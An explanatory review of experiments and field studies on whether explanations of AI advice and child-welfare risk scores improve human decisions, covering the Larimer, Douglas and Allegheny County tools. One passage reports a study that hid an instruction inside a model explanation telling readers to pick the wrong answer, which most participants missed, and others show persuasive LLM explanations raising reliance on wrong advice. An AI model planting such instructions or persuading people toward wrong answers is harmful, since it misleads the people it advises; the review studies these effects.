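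Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reached similar conclusions. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that advice from a model improved people's performance, but that adding explanations brought no further gain. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. That result concerns AI assistance in general, not explanations in particular, and advice can still improve a person's decisions. In the worked example, advice raises the person's right decisions from 70 to 79, one fewer than the model's 80.

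### Feature contributions

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like a caseworker's use of a risk score. Its 283 online participants used Portuguese university students' records, including grades, family background and debts, to predict who would drop out. The stated purpose of the predictions was to direct extra help to the students who needed it most. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction, saw the model's suggestion and made a final prediction. One group got no explanation. The other groups saw how each feature contributed to the model's suggestion, shown as colored highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

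Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time before seeing the model's suggestion and 72.3 percent afterward. When the suggestion contradicted their answer, they switched in 48 percent of cases where the model was right and 34 percent where it was wrong. The odds of switching were about five times as high with bar charts as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text, although both estimates are very imprecise. Highlights made no clear difference.

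Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI. They switched in 77 percent of cases when the model was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. People with experience switched in 51 percent of cases when the model was right and 37 percent when it was wrong.

Some of the difference between formats may come from a change of system, which weakens the comparison. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance and worked backward to produce the contributions. The bar charts and text came from a real regression model explained with SHAP.

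Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, asking readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those tested missed it. The case was easy, and the model agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that disagreed. A caseworker who behaved the same way would skip the explanation for a score she expected, and would not notice if the score was high because of someone who no longer lived in the home.

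Other experiments found little benefit from feature contributions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each approved or rejected eight loans. The estimated effect of feature contributions on accuracy was positive but did not meet the study's threshold for significance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested 274 people and found no evidence that feature contributions, examples or both together improved any form of reliance.

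A 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had more favorable results. As Casolin and colleagues describe it, feature contributions led people to accept more good advice without significantly changing how much bad advice they resisted. In the worked example, that would mean 83 right decisions, more than the model alone would get. Feature contributions may also help experienced users more. Wang and Yin (2022) had people predict reoffending, and Cau and Spano report that feature contributions improved understanding and well-placed trust more when people knew something about the task.

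### Examples, counterfactuals and contrasts

Showing similar cases has produced contradictory results. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. In an earlier image-classification study they cite, examples helped people spot wrong advice. In another, on identifying birds, examples could be particularly deceptive. Screeners in Colorado objected to a similar-cases display on principle, and these results give agencies a second reason to test such a display before using it.

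Counterfactual explanations did better in the loan experiment. Cau and Spano conclude that these explanations increased reliance on the model when it was right. The published coefficients suggest a more useful effect if the analysis treated wrong advice as the reference case. On that reading, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only 0.03 when it was right. The improvement would then have come from people rejecting bad advice, which explanations rarely help them do.

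A follow-up analysis looked at a group of about 48 people, who rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions. This is too little evidence for choosing a display, but it is a good reason to run a larger test.

A contrastive explanation describes why the model chose one answer instead of another that the person was likely to prefer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose exercises to recommend. The system predicted what a typical person would choose and explained only where the AI's choice differed. Participants who saw these explanations became better at doing the task without help than those who saw an ordinary justification of the AI's choice, and their decisions were no less accurate in the meantime.

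The system used a single prediction of what people in general would choose, without tailoring it to the individual. Its contrasts did somewhat better than contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment covered only short-term learning. An agency that wanted to try this would need to know what its screeners tend to think before they see a score. Douglas County's teams already make a preliminary decision before seeing the score, so they could supply this. An explanation might then read, "Teams usually screen out allegations like this one, but the score is high because of three reports about the same household since March." However, the model would have to recognize similar allegations, which the county's model can't do.

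### Written explanations

People tend to like explanations in prose, and in earlier tests they said that prose helped them know when to trust a model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether prose explanations do help with this. In the study, 320 online participants saw GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

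Accuracy was about the same in every group. Written explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, more persuasive language did not lower accuracy. In exploratory analyses, however, it appeared to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they could have noticed that a convincing explanation could accompany a wrong prediction.

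GPT-4o made these predictions itself and then justified them, instead of putting SHAP values into words. But the text in the student dropout experiment did describe feature contributions, and it persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the model was wrong as when it was right.

Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment that measured separately how people responded to right and wrong advice. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model gave them advice based on photographs and specifications. Three automotive experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also saw a short written explanation, and some saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications.

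| | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points. Participants overruled wrong advice slightly less often. That fall could be due to chance, but each participant saw only about four cars with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real fall. People given both explanations and separate verdicts were right 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for those given only the overall advice. That gain came entirely from agreeing with the advice more often, and accepting every piece of advice would have scored 75 percent.

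When the separate verdicts agreed, people who saw them overruled wrong advice in 25 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent among people who didn't see them. Yet the advice was, by design, no more reliable when the verdicts agreed, and both verdicts came from the same language model. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement didn't change what people did.

A screening team could make a similar mistake with a risk score. If the explanation lists "prior referrals" at the top, a team that has just read about those referrals should, in principle, realize that it shouldn't count them twice. Given these results, it is just as plausible that the team would take the explanation as further confirmation.

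### When people can check the explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations helped with one kind of problem but not another. In their first experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the AI's answer and stayed at 49 percent after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

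A second experiment, with 100 people, again found no significant gain from explanations on these puzzles. The third, with 80 people in groups of 20, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
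| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People given AI-written explanations were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still missed over half of its errors. The evidence that they corrected more errors is less secure than the evidence that they were more accurate. The paper reports the same test statistic for both results, so one of them is probably a copying error.

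The results probably differ between tasks because readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, while a heatmap gives them nothing to check. That can't be the whole reason, because expert-written explanations should have been just as easy to check but helped much less. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues offer other support for the idea, arguing that people accept advice blindly when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. In five studies, they found that easier-to-understand explanations could reduce over-reliance, and that people engaged with explanations more often when accuracy earned them more money.

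Feature contributions can help a screener find a wrong or outdated record, but not a wrong weight. If she sees "four prior referrals: +1.20", she can open the referrals and find out whether they are about this family, whether two of them describe the same incident, and whether the adult involved still lives there. She cannot check whether four referrals deserve +1.20. Even checking the records requires a link to them. Workers in Allegheny County asked for such links, and these experiments suggest that the links would help more than a more polished chart.

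### Making people think first

Several experiments varied the timing of the advice instead of adding an explanation. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had one group make its own risk assessments before seeing the model's. According to Spillner and colleagues, deciding first improved the combined performance of people and model. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think. Taken together, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. Raees and Papangelis's review lists such methods among those that improved appropriate reliance, and feature-based and example-based explanations among those with no effect.

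A drawback is that people may become attached to their first answer. In the student dropout experiment, participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. If thinking first led people in the worked example to resist nine of the ten pieces of bad advice but accept only ten of the 20 good ones, they would still get 79 cases right. Whether an agency should accept that trade-off depends on whether following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

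These results support Douglas County's decision to show the score last, since the county was worried that teams would defer to it. They don't show that teams will make good use of a score they see after making up their minds.

More time to think doesn't always help. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 online participants to diagnose a made-up disease in imaginary creatures, with AI advice but no explanations. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus for mistakes. That group took longer over its diagnoses but followed wrong advice more often. Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the cause may have been the money or the demanding accuracy target rather than a sense of what was at stake for the patient. Still, it isn't safe to assume that caseworkers will be more critical of a score simply because a child's safety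 is involved.

### Doctors, ward managers and social workers

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) is a newer experiment with professionals, in which doctors diagnosed 30 patients with the help of a simulated AI. The doctors were right 74 percent of the time without the AI, and the AI was right 71 percent of the time, so always following it would have made them less accurate. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8 percent otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

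Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the explanation according to the user's trust. The AI gave reasons for its advice when trust was low, and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent across the doctors and a separate group of laypeople answering science questions. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

Expertise alone evidently didn't protect the doctors from over-reliance, although there were only 20 in each group. The method would be hard to copy at a hotline because it relied on asking users after every case how much they trusted the system, and attempts to infer this from their behavior worked poorly. The doctors also got immediate feedback, which let them adjust their trust, whereas a screener may wait two years to learn whether a child was removed. But an agency could still give reasons against the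 score as well as for it. For example, it could add a note to high scores that they ignore the caller's allegation, which wouldn't require measuring anyone's trust.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan without explanations and six with them. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

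Explanations drew staff's attention from the shift plan to the suggestions but barely changed how many suggestions they accepted. The share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19 to 24 percent, while the share spent on the plan fell from 73 to 65 percent. Staff accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence was almost the same. The researchers think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but staff may instead have checked it less carefully than they should have. The study can't distinguish between these interpretations because it didn't record whether the suggestions were good. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

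The same staff often misread shaded bands that were wider when a forecast was less certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.94 for identifying the days that needed action but only 0.38 for identifying the days with the most certain forecasts. Their confidence in their decisions also fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the bands appeared.

Experiments with social workers are scarce. Neither the Sibyl study nor the randomized experiment on child maltreatment screening by Kawakami and colleagues compared decisions made with and without a list of factors, so neither shows whether adding such a list to a risk score would improve caseworkers' decisions.

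### From online participants to a screening team

Some of these findings probably apply to caseworkers. Many kinds of people pay less attention to advice that agrees with them, and the most common reason Colorado's screeners gave for trusting a score was that it matched their own view. Limited time should make this inattention worse. A team with a dozen minutes per report has more time than an online participant who decides in seconds, but its members also have to read a file and persuade their colleagues.

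The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over. In the used-car experiment, the AI was more accurate than the average participant, so agreeing with it more often made participants more accurate. A child welfare model may well predict removal better than a caseworker, but the caseworker is deciding whether an allegation needs investigating. If she judges that better than the model, the same increase in agreement could make her decisions worse, as in the reversed version of the worked example.

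The experiments may also understate what explanations could do. In the loan, income and student dropout tasks, participants worked from the same kind of data as the model and had no way to find out more about the person. Caseworkers in Colorado know what the caller said, which is not in the model's data, and can discover that a record is out of date. An explanation is most useful to someone who has information that the model lacks, and most online experiments do not test that situation.

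The experiments described here also tested people deciding alone. A team might use explanations better, because one member can challenge a factor that another would have accepted. It might also use them worse, if members who have read the same file treat their agreement with each other and with the score as independent evidence. The used-car results make the second outcome a concern, but they are not evidence about teams.

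Measures of decision quality are hard to apply to a screening decision. A diagnosis or an answer to a logic problem is right or wrong, but a risk score only estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home. If the child stays at home, the score and the team's decision to investigate weren't necessarily wrong.

The decision to investigate a referral may have no clear right answer, so an agency could instead test whether teams notice deliberate errors. It could take past referrals and add mistakes to some of them, such as another man's jail record or a referral counted twice. Some teams would see only the resulting score, and others would also see the feature contributions, with links to the records. The agency would know where the mistakes were, so it could count how many each group caught and how often each group wrongly dismissed a sound score.

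## Field trials and case records of decisions made with a score

Caseworkers in Colorado and Pennsylvania have seen risk scores while making thousands of real decisions. In Colorado, researchers ran randomized trials in which teams saw the score for some families and not for others. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers studied records of past decisions, including a long period when a software fault gave staff wrong scores. Nobody in these studies saw a list of the factors behind a score, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations.

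### The Larimer County trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in Larimer County from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomized households rather than caseworkers. The team could open the tool and see the scores for families in the intervention group. The tool showed no score for control families, and the team continued its usual discussion. The final sample had 4,681 children on 2,832 reports.

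A household kept its assigned status if someone reported it again. The average child came up about twice during the study, so a new draw each time would have mixed the two groups. Keeping the status consistent was hard because the families in these reports often share homes, split up and recombine, so the researchers randomized mothers and gave each child the mother's status.

Teams did not have to look at the score, and managers didn't monitor whether they did. Teams recorded a score in their notes in 73 percent of the cases where one was available. They probably looked at scores more often than that, since some teams may have looked without writing it down.

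An agency's own records are a poor test of whether a tool protects children, because an agency that investigates more families will find more maltreatment. Grimon and Mills therefore linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the teams could not see. They counted visits from 30 days after the report, to exclude medical checks that an investigation might prompt, and combined five types of visit into an index of harm.

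| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.660 | −0.10 | 10% level |
| Injury | 0.210 | −0.060 | 5% level |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.168 | −0.020 | Not significant |
| Intentional injury | 0.020 | −0.007 | Not significant |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.013 | −0.001 | Not significant |

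Hospital visits for injuries fell from 21 to 15 per hundred children, or 29 percent, though the data are compatible with a fall of between about 6 and 51 percent. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in child injuries, which is a slightly broader claim than a count of hospital visits supports. Families don't seem to have simply become warier of hospitals, because total visits barely changed.

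The score seems to have made the most difference at the highest levels of harm. With the score available, a child was about two thirds less likely to be in the worst one percent of the harm index, but one percent of this sample is only about 34 children.

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children overall for investigation, and access to the score made no measurable difference to that rate. Teams with access to the score did not investigate more of the children with high scores either.

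### How a score could help without being followed

Teams with the score didn't send more investigators to high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills argue that the score still protected people because the teams got better at choosing among families with similar scores.

The study's best evidence comes from the children whom teams screened out, who later came to less harm if the team had had access to the score. Nobody investigated their families after that report, and the two groups were alike to begin with, so the difference should come from which children the teams screened out. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The children whom teams screened in provide supporting evidence. Investigators found an existing injury on about 11 percent of them when the team had access to the score and 6 percent when it didn't, and the investigators themselves had no access to the tool.

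The proposed mechanism is that the score shifts the team's attention. Looking up a family's history takes effort, and the score condenses that history into a number, so the team can concentrate on what the score leaves out, such as the caller's current allegations and who has custody of the children.

The researchers looked for this shift in the teams' typed notes. When the score was available, the share of discussions that mentioned custody or other children in the family rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share that included a word about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent.

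This is fairly weak support. The changes are small, and the first narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers chose their word lists after two automatic methods of text analysis found no pattern. The list of time words also mixes terms for the present and the past, so a rise in the total can't show that teams moved from the old reports to the new one.

Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those about children with a recent hospital visit. On simpler reports, the score made no measurable difference. This pattern fits the theory that the score helped mainly by freeing up time and thought, but it could also have arisen because children in complicated cases had more harm to prevent.

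Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that something other than the number itself may have helped. Seeing any score could have prompted teams to think harder about the family's history, in which case a simple reminder on the screen might have achieved some of the same benefit.

### Weaknesses of the trial

The hospital results come from the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction, but added it because children who entered later had too few months of hospital records and because control families' scores became visible once the trial ended. Both reasons are sensible, but the restriction matters because the result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. Across all 4,681 children, the harm index falls by 0.049 standard deviations instead of 0.061, and the fall is significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers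 also had not specified in their plan how to combine the five types of visit. An index based on whether a child had each type of visit, rather than how many, gives a similar estimate that isn't significant.

The randomization had faults too. The developers' software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. An attempted repair then made large groups of siblings more likely to get the score if the records listed no mother, and the analysis had to correct for this. Children in the intervention group were also somewhat less likely to have been to a hospital before the trial, which matters because the study measures hospital visits. Adjusting for this and other background differences changes the main estimate very little, from 0.061 to 0.056.

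An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. That sample included 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody used the tool. The current version excludes them, which makes sense because a score can't influence people who never see it, and the pattern disappears. The original result was never secure, since it was only marginally significant and depended on those 544 children.

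The racial results are based on even fewer children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated roughly 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of other children. Teams with the score investigated about 32 and 30 percent. (The paper's text gives the original gap as 60 percentage points, but its table implies about 43.) The whole sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The researchers originally planned to use the full 1-to-20 score instead of splitting it at the median, and in that analysis the reduction in the gap is smaller and not statistically significant. The finding justifies another trial in a county with more Black families, but this evidence is too weak for an agency to expect the same result.

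### What a list of factors might have added

Larimer County's screen showed no feature contributions, so its caseworkers had no local explanation of any child's score. They did have a global explanation, since they knew which records the model used, and they had helped design the tool.

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a score can be useful without a local explanation. It can't show how much the global explanation contributed, because the same trained caseworkers handled both groups of families. A county that installed the same screen without training its caseworkers might get a different result.

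Under the attention theory, listing the factors behind a score could help or hinder a team. If "four prior referrals" appeared at the top of the screen, the team could stop wondering what had raised the score and move on to the allegation. But the list could also draw the team back into the family's history, which the score had allowed it to spend less time on.

A trial with the same design could test the effect of listing a score's main factors by showing some families' scores alone and others' with the list. It would have to be large, because the score's own effect on harm was barely detectable with 3,431 children. If the list added an effect half as large, researchers would need about four times as many children, or nearly 14,000, to detect it equally well. Enrolling them would take four years at the Larimer trial's first-year rate. Changes in what teams discuss, or in which records they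 open, would probably show up much sooner.

### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman carried out the other randomized trial, in Douglas County. According to Grimon and Mills, the three randomized by team and day instead of by household. A score might therefore be available for a family's first report but not for its second.

This design suits a study of how a score affects a team's immediate decision. It is less suited to measuring how children fare over the following year, because the same child can move between groups. It avoids one risk in the Larimer design, where a team might discuss a family with a score and then one without it in the same meeting, and carry habits from the first discussion into the second. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this carryover and found none.

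The Douglas County work has been cited as an example of decision support changing how much or in what way people intervene. In Larimer County, neither the number nor the type of interventions changed measurably. The two counties' tools are closely related, so the difference may lie in how the teams used them. Since neither screen listed any factors, we can't tell from the comparison whether an explanation would have made the teams behave more alike.

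### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County accidentally showed caseworkers wrong scores for real children, which no agency could ethically do as an experiment. After the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) went live in August 2016, the database queries that supplied its inputs sometimes returned zero instead of the true value. For a boy with three earlier reports, the model might receive a count of zero and give him too low a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the county did not fix the problem until February 2019. Until then the screeners did not know about it, although they could look up the correct records.

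De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed the score blindly. They compared the displayed score with a corrected score, which the model produced later from the right inputs. The corrected score could still be wrong about the child. If staff had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the corrected score was.

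Staff did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose corrected score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

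Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the fault in 2022 in a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which added a breakdown of the errors. Of 10,946 reports, the displayed score was right in 22 percent, too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent. Most of the errors were small, but even a small one could remove the "mandatory screen-in" label, which at that time appeared when the score for removal from home was 18 or more. The label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and it appeared by mistake on only 41.

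### Did caseworkers notice the errors?

The 2022 paper is cautious about concluding that staff caught the tool's mistakes, because the errors were not random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts a score most when there were records to count, so the families with understated scores were probably those with longer records. A screener who reads about four earlier reports on such a family and screens it in will appear in the data to have corrected the score, even if she never looked at it.

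Fogliato and colleagues compared reports that had the same corrected score, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If staff had only compensated for the error, they would have treated the two groups alike, so the families with understated scores must have looked riskier for some other reason. After an investigation, these families were also more likely to receive services.

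Staff decisions followed the displayed score more closely after the repair. Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that, for Black and white children, each extra point on the score went with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.6 percentage points before the repair and 1.9 in the rest of 2019. The county also changed the model during 2019, so the repair may not be the whole cause. Staff may have sensed that the earlier scores were unreliable. But staff and the model used many of the same records, so staff decisions would match the score more often once the model processed those records correctly, even if staff gave the score no more attention than before.

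The evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high is much weaker. In the 2020 study, staff screened in 66 percent of reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. If the 2020 sample had about as many mistaken labels as the later one, the 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

The follow-up hints that staff relied too much on the labels rather than catching the mistakes. The odds of an investigation were more than twice as high for reports with a mistaken label as for comparable reports without one, and when staff investigated a mislabeled report, the family was less likely to receive services. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

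A screener can discover that a score is too low by finding history that the score doesn't seem to reflect. A score that is too high is harder to notice, because nothing in the file shows the error. Staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider two effects that displaying the tool's inputs might have had. Staff might have spotted the fault, since a line reading "prior reports: 0" would look absurd beside a file containing four. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the files, which would have removed their main protection. The records don't show which is more likely, but they do show that a fault affecting most scores lasted two and a half years on a screen that gave staff no inputs to check. An agency that adds a list of factors should therefore keep the original records easy to open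 and expect staff to keep using them.

### How often staff accept the default

Allegheny's staff followed the mandatory label about two thirds of the time in these years. De-Arteaga and colleagues found 66 percent in data up to December 2017, and Cheng and Chouldechova found 63 percent among 1,494 reports up to July 2018. The label clearly didn't determine the decision, since staff screened out about a third of the reports that carried it, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

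The agreement rate is a poor measure of the label's influence. Before the tool existed, staff already investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the label. Afterward they investigated 71 percent, so most of the agreement would probably have happened without the tool.

Even the rise of 13 percentage points may have had little to do with the label. In the 2022 analysis, staff investigated qualifying reports at about the same rate whether or not the fault had removed the label. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these reports still showed a fairly high score. They also suggest that the tool's arrival may have made staff pay more attention to signs of risk in a family's history. If so, the tool worked partly by changing what staff looked at. Grimon and Mills propose a similar effect in Larimer County, but they suggest that attention there shifted toward what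 the score omits.

Some evidence suggests that decisions improved. After the tool arrived, the share of investigations that ended with the county opening a case rose from 18 to 21 percent, and the share it connected to an already open case rose from 19 to 23 percent. But the county makes those decisions, so they are a less independent test than hospital records.

The Larimer County trial gives a reason not to make such defaults stricter. Teams that could not see the score screened out some children with a score of 20 who later came to serious harm. When teams could see the score, the children they screened out at 20 did little worse than the average child in the control group, although this improvement is significant only at the 10 percent level. Grimon and Mills calculate that investigating every child with a score of 20 would increase investigations by a fifth, for a modest benefit.

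An agreement rate also does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A supervisor might screen out a labeled report because the father with the jail record has moved away, or to reduce the day's workload, and both decisions would count the same. To tell them apart, an agency would need both the factors behind each score and the written reasons that Allegheny's 2019 rules required.

### Experienced and newer screeners

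Cheng and Chouldechova divided Allegheny's 76 screeners by experience. Eleven were classed as senior because they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool was introduced. Sixteen were classed as junior because they had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary or occasional staff.

At every displayed score, senior screeners were more likely than junior ones to screen in a report for investigation. For similar reports with a roughly average score of 13, the gap was about six percentage points. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point rise in their chance of screening in a report, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

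One explanation is that senior staff had learned to judge a report without a score and kept doing so. Another is that they got the harder cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes assign complex reports to experienced screeners. The two groups' cases had nearly identical average scores, but those averages might not capture that complexity.

Experience made no clear difference to how staff dealt with the fault. Excluding reports with a mandatory label, the chance of an investigation rose by about 14 or 15 percentage points in all three groups when the displayed score was too low. If compensating for a wrong score took years of practice, the senior screeners should have done better. This is another reason to suspect that much of the apparent correction came from screeners reading the file as usual.

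These records don't show whether a decision was right, so nobody can tell from them which group used the score better. But newer staff seem to rely on the score slightly more, so a good explanation could help them most. They may also be the easiest to mislead, as people with no experience of AI were in the student dropout experiment. As senior screeners leave, the hotline will have fewer people who remember making these decisions without a score.

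### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Before Allegheny County introduced the AFST, staff screened in 68 percent of reports involving a Black child and 59 percent of others. Afterward the figures were 62 and 53 percent. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the tool did not change the gap, which stayed at nine percentage points. If the county had instead investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points.

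Grimon and Mills cite two evaluations that are more favorable to the tool. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) and Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan (2024) found that racial disparities in Allegheny's interventions fell after the county introduced the tool. The results for children's welfare were less clear. The county commissioned the first evaluation, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead the research program behind the tool. These ties are a reason to give weight to the null result from a separate group, though they don't make the findings wrong.

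All of these studies compare periods before and after the tool's introduction, or do something similar, so any other change at the agency could affect the results. Fogliato and colleagues checked for an existing trend by comparing 2015 with the first months of 2016, and found that screening rates at each score had hardly changed. This makes it more likely that later changes came from the tool, but something else that happened in the same months could still have caused them.

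The software fault further complicates the comparison because Black children's scores were more often too low and white children's were more often too high. Among children with the same displayed score, Black children therefore tended to have higher correctly calculated scores than white children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children than white children with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for the direction of the error.

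After the repair, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points, and adjusting for the allegations and other details of the report reduced it to less than one point. Staff may therefore have treated similar reports alike. But those details come partly from the caller, and if callers describe Black families in more alarming terms, adjusting for them will hide the bias.

None of these comparisons explains why the score alone would have produced a larger gap than the staff did. The cause could be jail records, earlier reports or use of public benefits, and each would call for a different response. For its 2019 LASSO model, the county could have calculated exactly how much each feature contributed to the average difference in log-odds between Black and white children. This global explanation would not have required changing the caseworkers' screen.

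## How caseworkers talk about and respond to scores

Case records show what staff decided after seeing a score but not how they interpreted it, so researchers recorded screening teams in Douglas County, Colorado, and watched and interviewed hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Neither county's screen listed the factors behind a score, so caseworkers formed their own theories of how the model worked. They used these theories, some of which were wrong, to decide when to ignore the model.

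### The Douglas County recordings

The 41 recorded meetings took place during a randomized trial, soon after the tool was introduced in Douglas County, so only some teams could see a score. Eiermann and colleagues don't report how many of the 207 reports came with one. Their transcripts therefore show how teams reacted to scores, but not how common each reaction was.

Every caseworker took a three-hour training course. Trainers explained that the score was based on past child welfare and benefits records, not on the current report, and that it did not determine the decision. But some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and one thought a high score simply meant "there's a lot of risk factors". Usually, though, at least one person in the room could explain what the scores meant.

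The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached an initial assessment before opening the score. If the score matched their view, they said something like "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its assessment. A team would probably also have skipped a list of the factors behind such a score, even if the score was high for a bad reason.

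Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. A team has to screen a report in or out, and a 12 doesn't clearly support either choice. One team, unsure whether a complicated report justified an investigation, opened the score and found an 8, which seemed to them just as inconclusive.

The chart on the screen showed that a score below 9 meant less than a 5 percent chance of removal from home. The score ranks children, most of whom stay at home, but the team seems to have read the 8 as near the middle of a scale of danger. A list of factors might also have helped, because an 8 could mean that the family had little history, or that other factors offset a long one.

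### Right and wrong guesses about the model

Teams paid most attention to a score when it surprised them. They tried to explain the surprise, usually by looking for a flaw in the model rather than in their own assessment. Some guessed the score before opening it, mainly from how many "priors" the family had. In these meetings, "priors" covered both earlier contact with child protection and parents' court records. The model used only the earlier contact, and caseworkers often lost track of the difference.

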